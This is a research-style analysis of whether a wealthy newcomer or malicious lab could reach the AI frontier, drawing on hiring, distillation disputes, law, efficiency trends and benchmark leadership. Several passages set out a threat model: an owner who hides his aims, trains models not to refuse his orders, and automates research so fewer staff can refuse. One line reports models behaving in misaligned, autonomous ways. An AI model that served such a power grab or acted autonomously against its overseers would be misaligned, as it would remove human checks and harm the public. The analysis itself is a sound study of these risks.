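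Meta released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo. The team had rebuilt Meta's training methods from scratch, and Meta claimed it could now match its old Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute (Fortune, 2026). Maverick had disappointed, so the comparison is a favourable one, but it still suggests that a team of outsiders can make a struggling lab much more efficient within a year. Meta already had thousands of engineers and was spending at least $64 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, so a lab starting with neither would take longer.

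Meta found it harder to keep researchers than to recruit them. Rishabh Agarwal, who had moved to the superintelligence team from elsewhere in Meta, resigned within weeks of the team's launch. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, left to start his own company after friction with Wang.

The best-known case is Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff set up. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, a figure Meta called "inaccurate and ridiculous". He refused, then joined Meta in October 2025 for an undisclosed sum. TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving* says he left in September 2026, reportedly for Anthropic, after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse assistant. By then Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, and in August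 it added Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and then returned to OpenAI.

Estimates conflict on whether Meta hired more people than it lost. 宁 cites People in AI, a data provider, as reporting that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Zeki found three arrivals for every departure in 2025. The two sources probably cover different jobs and months, and neither has access to Meta's personnel records.

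### Is money enough?

AI researchers told The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* that it wasn't. As he left, Agarwal praised the lab's "talent and compute density" and wrote that he wanted "a different kind of risk". The investment firm SignalFire had found a similar pattern before Meta's campaign began. By its count, reported in Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years and Meta had kept 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

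Google DeepMind's recent history also suggests that researchers care about the work itself. In 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Former staff told Nolan that they had joined a research lab and ended up building products for Google. Zeki's founder thinks tighter publishing rules also contributed to the decline, but his only evidence is that the two happened at about the same time.

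But the current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan also mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 21% went to Meta. Another 25% went to Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that researchers value mission over pay, because TNW reports that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion in June 2026. Thinking Machines had a respected founder and its own mission, but still lost one co-founder after another to richer companies.

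Short tenure can also be a misleading sign of restlessness. 宁 reports that the median Anthropic researcher has been there for only 0.8 years. But the research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so at least 60% of them would have been there for less than a year even if nobody had quit.

Meta's experience suggests that money is better at attracting researchers than at keeping them. Attracting them may be enough for a malicious lab, which needs its top researchers only until the work is done. Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year, and the company launched its product before he left.

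### If the aims are bad and nobody says so

Researchers who choose jobs by mission can turn down a malicious one only if they know about it. The mining heir could offer high pay, plenty of chips and good colleagues, and he could truthfully say that he wants to build AGI first. Very little of the work would reveal his purpose, because a model that can plan, write code and run experiments is as useful to a drug company as to someone planning a coup, and engineers would train it the same way for either.

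So most of the staff wouldn't have to share his aims. The exceptions are the people who would decide whom the finished system obeys, train it to help with things that other labs' models refuse, or direct its use. That could be ten people or fifty, and no lab has tested this.

If each person who learns of the plan has a 5% chance of refusing to go along, independently of the others, the chance that everyone agrees is about 60% for ten people (0.95¹⁰) and about 8% for fifty (0.95⁵⁰). The heir would improve his odds by choosing his confidants carefully, but one refusal might encourage others.

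Keeping his aims quiet would make hiring harder for the heir in one respect. Banning publication would protect his lead by keeping his methods from rivals, but it would also put off some of the research-minded people DeepMind has been losing. He could instead look for people with fewer options, as Flapping Airplanes does by hiring students and other newcomers rather than famous researchers. But newcomers have never managed a frontier training run, so he would still need some people who had.

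A leading company whose controllers turned malicious would already have its staff, and stock would give them a reason to stay. About $48 billion of Anthropic's options had not yet vested in June, and employees who quit usually lose their unvested options. Jacob Coxon still resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Staff could also take other steps, such as alerting the authorities, depending on the law and what they have seen.

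### When the lab needs fewer people

Anyone who wants to seize power needs people to carry out the plan, and they can refuse. The owner of a frontier lab depends on researchers in the same way. If AI systems could do the research, he could dismiss most of the staff before his aims became visible and finish the project with a few loyal people. The systems would work for whoever controlled the weights. In the example above, cutting the number of people who must know from fifty to ten raises the chance that nobody refuses from 8% to 60%.

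Some of this automation is already under way. Anthropic reported in its listing documents that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

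So far, though, automation has not reduced staff numbers. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold while Claude was taking over the coding. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since a model can write a lot of code for an experiment that a person chose. The people who set a lab's direction are probably the hardest to replace, and they are also best placed to understand what the owner wants.

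A lab can't do without researchers until it has very capable AI, and it needs researchers to build that AI unless it can use someone else's. The check that researchers provide would therefore weaken late in the project, after hundreds of people had seen inside the lab. But that is also when the owner's aims would be most likely to show.

The AI systems may not reliably do what a malicious owner wants either. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". An owner with ten employees would have few people to notice if his own models did the same. He would also need staff to train the models not to refuse his orders, and those staff might work out why he wanted that.

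### What racing does to hiring

Competition has raised pay for ordinary researchers as well as stars. An algorithm researcher at a large Chinese company told 华尔街见闻 that ordinary researchers now expect at least 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), up from 1 million yuan the year before. Such salaries are a minor expense for a malicious lab with billions to spend, but a bigger obstacle for a lab that hopes to succeed with good ideas and little money.

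The same competition spreads know-how. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team in a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). 华尔街见闻 reports that a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot and worked on Kimi K3's coding abilities, an area where Z.ai had been strong. Trade-secret law restricts what people may take with them, and FutureSearch mentions agreements that keep some researchers from joining a competitor for 6 to 12 months. But a malicious lab could still hire people who had learned from several of its rivals. It would also lose people to those rivals, and they would have some idea of what the lab was doing.

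Racing has also made secretive new labs common. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop. It has advertised a single job, on a "small, in-person team". Singh reports that of the 29 young labs The Economist counted, fewer than 35% had released anything commercial and only slightly more than half had published any code. A malicious lab with a rich owner, no product and nothing published would resemble about a dozen of them.

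## How much of the leaders' knowledge can be obtained lawfully?

A newcomer has several lawful ways to learn what the leading labs know. It can hire their employees, read published papers, download open-weight models and pay to use the leaders' products. Distilling those products, which means training its own model on their outputs, may teach it more than ordinary use but usually breaks the provider's terms.

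### Papers, weights, products and people

Labs can learn working ideas from published papers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) traces distillation to Google researchers, who developed it in 2015 for recognising images and speech. Developers now use a version of it on language models. Bergal thought strong norms of openness in machine learning made knowledge spread quickly, and that labs would keep publishing because secrecy makes it harder to recruit. But papers usually leave out much of the recipe, such as the exact mix of data and the experiments that failed.

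A lab gets more from open-weight models, because it can use them as soon as it has the hardware to run them. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that on several benchmarks K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and trailed only those companies' newest flagships. A lab that starts from K3 doesn't have to repeat its pre-training run. It can also study the network's design, though usually not the training data.

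A newcomer can learn what is possible by using a leading product. Once a rival has sold a model that can do a day's programming unaided, nobody else needs to spend money finding out whether such a model can exist. The newcomer's engineers can also use the product to write code, as Anthropic's engineers use Claude, though the seller may have a better version in-house. Using the product requires the seller's consent. Anthropic doesn't permit access from within China, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treat training a competing model on their models' answers as a breach of their terms.

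The most valuable knowledge may fit into a sentence or two. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate that this is often true of "algorithmic secrets", the private insights labs use to design and train models. She said researchers frequently carry these secrets from one company to another when they change jobs. A recruit can explain why an approach failed, which a newcomer couldn't learn from the finished model. But each recruit knows only part of what their old employer did, and that knowledge starts to go out of date when they leave.

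### What distillation passes on

To distil a competitor's model, a lab sends it a very large number of prompts, discards the poor answers, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. If the lab can also get the competitor model's written reasoning, its own model can learn the steps as well as the result.

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distill commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies distilling their competitors' models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Both counts are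 Anthropic's own figures for its rivals' behaviour, and no outsider has been able to check them.

That month, US security agencies also named six Chinese companies and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Pre-training uses far more text than that. Even 100 billion tokens would be about 0.3% of the 35 trillion that Cunningham assumed for K3. But distilled answers probably matter most in post-training, which uses far fewer examples, so a small volume could still have a large effect.

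It is hard to establish how much distillation helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claims that competitors can acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so. Toner thinks distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up. The State Department warned in an April cable, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, that distilled models seem comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system".

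Some of the best evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted in May that the US government's plan would frighten Chinese labs. The companies' own safeguards seem to have had more effect. Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing its next flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

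These sources are anonymous, and new limits on renting chips abroad took effect in the same month, which makes the two causes hard to separate. If the accounts are right, distillation was saving these labs a meaningful amount of time. The accounts also suggest that a provider can reduce this benefit, but that a blocked lab will look for another provider.

### How fast a known ability gets cheaper

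A follower can also gain by waiting. As methods improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, so a developer needs less compute to reach a given ability. Suppose passing a particular programming test takes 100 units of compute this year. If efficiency triples each year, passing the same test will take about 33 units next year. At six times a year it will take about 17, and at 16 times about 6.

The last column of the table shows how long a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have to wait before it could reach the same ability, assuming it has 10 units throughout and learns of every improvement immediately.

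| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Wait for a lab with 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 33 | 11 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 17 | 2.8 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6 | 0.4 | 10 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 | 0.03 | 7 months |

Researchers disagree about which row is most accurate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved about three times a year, based on language models published between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about six times a year, with a very wide range. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for developers who are catching up.

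The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figures are a better guide to how much new methods help a lab at the frontier, where nobody knows in advance what will work. The MIRI figure measures how efficiently a later developer can repeat what an earlier one has done. The later developer knows the goal is reachable and can skip some dead ends. It may also be training on answers from stronger models released since then, in which case part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from distillation.

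The higher figures apply to a malicious lab while it is behind and the lower ones once it tries to lead, so a lab that caught up quickly would not continue at the same speed.

### What the law allows

A lab can lawfully read papers, hire people and use open-weight models within their licences, but theft and hacking are crimes. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's own AI chips. Toner describes him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

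It is harder to say what knowledge an engineer may lawfully take to a new employer in his head. In September 2025 Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of using recruitment to obtain trade secrets. A month earlier xAI had sued one of the recruits, Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI amend its complaint. Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports that she dismissed it again in June, for good.

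According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge found that xAI had not plausibly claimed that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former staff. She didn't rule that a company may use a rival's secrets. Sabah's *Elon Musk'ın şirketi xAI'ın 'ticari sırlarını çaldığı' iddiasıyla OpenAI'a açtığı dava düşürüldü*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that she criticised xAI for treating questions about a candidate's past work as requests for secrets.

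So a company that hires from a rival is fairly safe, at least in that court, if it asks ordinary interview questions. It is at more risk if it asks a recruit for a particular confidential method, and the recruit can be liable even when the new employer isn't. A malicious lab that obeyed the law would still learn a great deal, because much of an experienced researcher's value is judgement about what to try next, which is hard to claim as a trade secret.

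Distilling a model against its provider's terms is a breach of contract, and the provider can close the account and sue. Whether it is also trade secret theft is unsettled. Toner told the Senate in April that a lab which uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could "potentially" be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. US officials call the practice theft, but they have mainly threatened financial sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The government can impose both without a trial. China's commerce ministry says the accusations have no factual or legal basis. Just Security published an argument for using existing legal powers against unauthorized distillation in escalating phases.

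Whether distillation is lawful also depends on how the lab gets access. A company that opened a paid account in its own name and trained on the answers would be breaking its agreement with the provider. Opening thousands of accounts in false names looks much more like fraud, and a lab that did this would no longer be using lawful means, whatever a court decided about trade secrets. The large campaigns that Anthropic describes relied on such accounts. A lawful lab would get much less from distillation than the Chinese companies allegedly did, because a provider that could see who was sending millions of prompts would probably cut the lab off.

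The law is less clear on data obtained through third parties. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports an allegation that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts it had bought from data vendors. Such a buyer may have no contract with Anthropic to break. The same is true of someone who downloads an open-weight model that learned from Claude, and most users couldn't tell how much it had learned from Claude.

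The law on ordinary training data is also unsettled. In a 2025 case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup of California held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use under US law, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In a similar case that year, another California judge ruled for Meta but warned that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. Neither ruling binds other courts, and other countries have different rules. A malicious lab with a billion dollars for data could avoid most of this risk by buying books and paying people to write examples, as its competitors do.

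### The case of Kimi K3

K3 is the most disputed example of a follower coming close to the frontier. Six days after Moonshot unveiled it, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced public model. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched rapidly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He made his claim about Nvidia chips, which he identified as GB300s, at the same time. Stan (2026), in *White House*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

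Moonshot told China's National Business Daily that the improvement came from original changes to K3's architecture (NDTV, *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded". Researchers noted that the White House had produced no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Others doubted that Fable could have been the main source, because the two models launched so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

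Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers statistically and found that the model identified itself as Claude in a significant share of cases. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude. The finding doesn't show how the text got there or which version of Claude produced it. Claude's answers are common enough on the public internet that any model trained on web pages would pick up some of them.

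In its September report, Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. It alleges that Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and trained on the replies, including nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus models. If this is accurate, Moonshot may well have distilled Claude on a large scale while taking relatively little from Fable. In that case, Kratsios's critics and Anthropic could both be largely right.

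Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation, from the chips or from the ideas of the company's own researchers. Transformer, which favours tighter chip controls, concedes that the share due to distillation is unknown. To measure it, someone would have to train K3 again without the distilled data and compare the results.

A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. This gives a rough indication of how much the company depends on chips. A source said that losing distillation had slowed Moonshot too, but there is no comparable estimate of that effect. Liang's complaints at DeepSeek also point to chips, but one anonymous forecast is not enough to establish whether chips or distillation matters more.

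If architecture explains most of K3's success, a malicious lab could study the published model and use the same design without breaking any rule. But if the success came mostly from forbidden distillation, K3 is poor evidence that a lawful lab could come as close to the frontier with as little compute, though the lab could still download K3 itself.

### Why copying doesn't put a lab in front

These channels all carry knowledge of what another lab has already done. Papers describe finished experiments, and recruits know about the work at their previous lab. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers, so it gets no good answers to problems the teacher can't solve. Copying can therefore bring a follower closer to the frontier, but it doesn't provide the knowledge needed to go beyond it.

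A student can still end up better than its teacher. A lab could combine answers from several models with different strengths, or train the student further by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematical proofs. But the extra ability then comes from the lab's own research, and the lab has to pay for the experiments. Copying could most plausibly help a malicious lab win indirectly, by letting it reach the leaders' recent level cheaply and concentrate what it saves on the final step.

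The leaders would be working on that step too, with more compute and from a more advanced starting point. Efficiency improvements that everyone can use don't remove their advantage. Suppose AGI would take 1,000 units of compute with today's methods, the leader has 100 units and the malicious lab has 10. If efficiency improves sixfold each year and neither buys more chips, the leader would have enough compute for AGI in about 15 months and the malicious lab in about 31. Faster improvement would shorten both times but wouldn't change which lab gets there first.

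The malicious lab could overtake the leaders if it found a much better method and kept it secret. It would have the advantage of reading everything others published while publishing nothing itself, but secrecy wouldn't make it more likely to find such a method.

### What racing does to the spread of knowledge

Racing gives the leaders a reason to tighten their publishing rules, since every method they describe helps a competitor. Google DeepMind has already tightened its rules. Racing also gives the leaders a shared interest in keeping followers from catching up. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about attempts to copy their models.

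Racing leads labs that are behind to share more of their work. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies won trust and users around the world by publishing their weights and architectures, though this cost them revenue. A company that doesn't have the best model to sell can still attract users by releasing the best free one. A malicious lab benefits from these releases as much as anyone else, and it probably gains more from a strong open-weight model than it loses when the leaders withhold papers, because the model spares it a whole training run.

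Governments may not let this continue. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement. ChinaTalk notes that what counts as an export is less clear for an AI model than for a metal ingot, so the effect on open-weight releases depends on how officials apply the rules. If they apply them strictly, a malicious lab abroad could no longer get new Chinese models for free, but it could keep those it had already downloaded.

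## Has a newcomer ever caught up with or overtaken the leaders?

One newcomer, Anthropic, has overtaken the leaders. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and its Claude 3 Opus model ended the long lead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Epoch AI, which calculates the index, dates the change to 29 February 2024.

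Anthropic's founders already knew how to build a frontier model, because several of them had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They had also helped show that models improve predictably as developers add compute and data, which gave them a reason to spend heavily before they had anything to sell. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first round, in 2021. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Google also invested and supplied chips.

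A malicious lab could try the same route. People who leave a leading lab together take years of its experience with them, and cloud companies that want a model to sell may help pay for the chips. But Anthropic entered when competing cost far less. Matching OpenAI's research with rented chips in 2026 would cost $27 billion a year, and Anthropic's first $124 million would cover less than two days of that.

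### Who has held the record

To calculate the index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's capability to the score it should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare models that took different tests. It set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. According to Epoch, the highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

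GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. Over the next 28 months, to June 2026, 17 models held it for a median of about seven weeks each. Many of them replaced a model from the same company, though The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times. By Epoch's dates and scores, OpenAI held the record from September 2024 to November 2025, except for about three weeks in the spring of 2025 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. Globaia, which charts the same data, counts 12 changes between labs from March 2023 to November 2026.

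Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. When Epoch next published its scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, by 161.3 to 161.0, because Epoch re-estimates every score as new results come in. Both scores have a margin of error of several points.

Every record holder since March 2023 has come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and that still seems to be true in December 2026. The latest record in Globaia's chart, from November, is 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI and Google were leaders before the list began, so Anthropic is the only newcomer on it.

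### Later entrants

Several labs have tried since, some with far more money than Anthropic had at the start. In the table, a model counts as near the frontier if it scored within about five points of the record at the time, which is roughly four months of progress. The last column compares models that four of the labs released in April 2026, using a single edition of Epoch AI's scores. The record at the end of that month was 161.3.

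| Lab | Founded or restarted | Resources | A model near the frontier | April 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2023 | Musk's fortune, later some of the largest data centres | Grok 4, July 2025, after about two years | 148.9 |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | June 2025 | Meta's cash, chips and engineers | Muse Spark, April 2026, after nine months | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | A Chinese hedge fund's money and chips | Updated R1, May 2025, after about two years | 149.7 |
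| Moonshot | 2023 | Venture capital | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025, after under three years | 151.4 |
| Xiaomi | First model in 2025 | Profits from phones and cars | Not compared | Not compared |
| Mistral | 2023 | Former DeepMind and Meta researchers, venture capital | Not compared | Not compared |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $8 billion and Sutskever's reputation | No product | No product |

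Meta made the fastest recovery. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Scout scored 130.5, about 14 points below the record. A year later, after Meta's hiring campaign, its Muse Spark was about three points below the record. Scout was one of the smaller Llama 4 models, so the comparison exaggerates the gain, but a rich company with a failing programme still got close to the leaders within a year.

Meta then passed Google, one of the three record holders. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own index, ranked Meta third among labs in September, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The Code, a newsletter that reproduced the scores, lists 48 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 53 for each of the two leading models. These scores can't be compared with older ones because Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on the previous version days earlier.

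xAI's record is less steady. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored 147.1, the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months before. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, against 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which appeared a month later and scored 150. Epoch labels both estimates speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train a weaker model.

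By April 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta scored less than two points higher than Grok 4, while the highest score by any model had risen to more than 11 points above GPT-5's. But in September Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6 at 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best released model. OpenAI regained its advantage within days by releasing GPT-6 Astra.

The Chinese labs came close with much less compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of its estimate for Grok 4. V4 Pro scored higher than Grok 4, though DeepSeek had nine more months of published methods to draw on. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, at about a third of the cost per task. Distillation may have contributed to that result, as American officials allege.

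Near-ties like this one may make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Results on an unfamiliar test are consistent with this. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, Claude Fable 5.1 had a pass rate of 9.6% and Kimi K3 had zero. But this is a single test from one vendor, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 4.8%, slightly less than newer models from Meta and xAI.

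There is less evidence about the other three labs. In June, Artificial Analysis listed a model from Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 series just behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 43 to Claude Fable 5's 60. Mistral Large 4 passed none of Surge's tax tasks. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing to test.

### Turning the record into odds

Of the eight entrants made up of Anthropic and the seven labs in the table, one has held the record. This base rate is crude because it leaves out labs that failed before anyone noticed them, and because several of the eight are too young to judge. Including the 29 young labs that The Economist counted lowers the rate to about 3%, but most of those are even younger, and many aren't trying to build the best general model.

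A newcomer is also more likely to lead at some point than to lead on the day AGI arrives. Anthropic's two record holders of 2024 together led for at most 142 days. By Epoch's July 2026 scores, no other Anthropic model had led since, so Anthropic, the most successful newcomer, had led for about a sixth of the time since it first took the lead. Suppose a newcomer has a one-in-eight chance of ever leading and, if it does, a one-in-six chance of leading on a given day. If AGI had arrived on a random day in that period, the newcomer would have had about a 2% chance of being in front.

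The 2% estimate could be too low for a lab that is already near the front, as Anthropic's much stronger position in late 2026 suggests. It could be too high for a lab starting now, since entry has become so much more expensive. The estimate is for one typical newcomer, whatever its aims. Of the four chances, it is the chance of finishing first, and it applies only to a lab that has already found the money and people.

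### How far behind the followers are

Most open-weight models near the frontier come from followers, so researchers often use them to measure how far followers trail the leaders. They usually take an open model's score and calculate how much earlier a closed model first reached it. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months and the average gap at 8 points.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap with the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from the first to the second. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. Some models also trailed by more than four months in the scores Epoch published that summer. Kimi K2.6 came out five months after the first closed model to beat its score, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, seven months after.

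Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that DeepSeek estimated V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. This is probably a better guide to the minimum lag than to the maximum, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is. Epoch scored V4 Pro just below GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. But the margin of error on V4 Pro's score runs from 146.9 to 156.9, which covers more than eight months of progress, so no single model's lag can be known to within a month or two.

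In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Does a short lag mean that anyone rich can win?

A lag of a few months makes it look as though a lab could buy first place. Meta's recovery is the best evidence for this, because the company used cash, chips and a recruited team to close most of a large gap in under a year.

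Closing the rest of the gap is harder because the leaders keep improving. If they gain 14 points a year, a lab 8 points behind has to gain 22 to catch up within a year, more than one and a half times their rate. Meta gained 24 points in a year, from Scout to Muse Spark. But much of that gain came from learning to do what other labs had already done, and a lab has less of that left to learn as it nears the leaders. Five months after Muse Spark came out, Meta was in third place.

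Outspending the leaders hasn't been enough to overtake them either. xAI apparently outspent them on at least one training run and didn't take the record. Anthropic took it with less money than Google or Microsoft-backed OpenAI could draw on, which suggests that experience and judgement mattered a good deal. A wealthy malicious lab could therefore expect to be only months behind the leaders, perhaps in one to three years, but it would still need something besides money to pass them.

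### Do followers stay close only because there is a leader?

A lag that rarely closes could mean that followers depend on the leaders' work. A lab that learns mainly by copying has to wait for a model to appear and then needs time to copy it, which would explain why Chinese labs have never been less than four months behind.

A steady lag could also arise without any copying. If better methods help both labs equally, a follower with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute will always trail by the same time:

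lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly improvement in efficiency)

The size of the lag helps to distinguish these explanations. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for how efficiently it is used) as DeepSeek had in total. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the estimate for the frontier, a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute should trail by about 14 months. If it improves 16-fold to 60-fold a year, the estimate for developers who are catching up, the lag should be six to nine months.

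The measured lags of four to eight months fit the faster rates much better. Followers therefore seem to get more from their compute than the leaders do, as you would expect if they are learning from the leaders' work. This test is rough because OpenAI's total advantage over DeepSeek is larger than eightfold and effective compute already includes some differences in method. Correcting for the larger advantage would make followers appear to rely even more on existing work.

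Dependence doesn't explain every case. xAI and Meta have plenty of chips, and how far they trail the leaders has varied with how well their own projects went. Anthropic depended on knowledge its founders had brought from OpenAI, but still overtook it. A malicious lab that had caught up by copying could also overtake the leaders if its own researchers were good enough.

### Models that outsiders haven't scored

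These comparisons cover only released models, and a leader's best model may be unreleased. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and that partner organisations were already using it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Ordinary customers couldn't use a model of this class until Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June.

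In those weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro topped Epoch's index, which lists an early version of Mythos without a score. But according to Transformer's account of the tests at the time, GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, and if anything slightly worse. Anyone comparing a Chinese model with the best released model in May would have missed at least a month of Anthropic's lead, and probably more, since Anthropic must have finished Mythos before announcing it.

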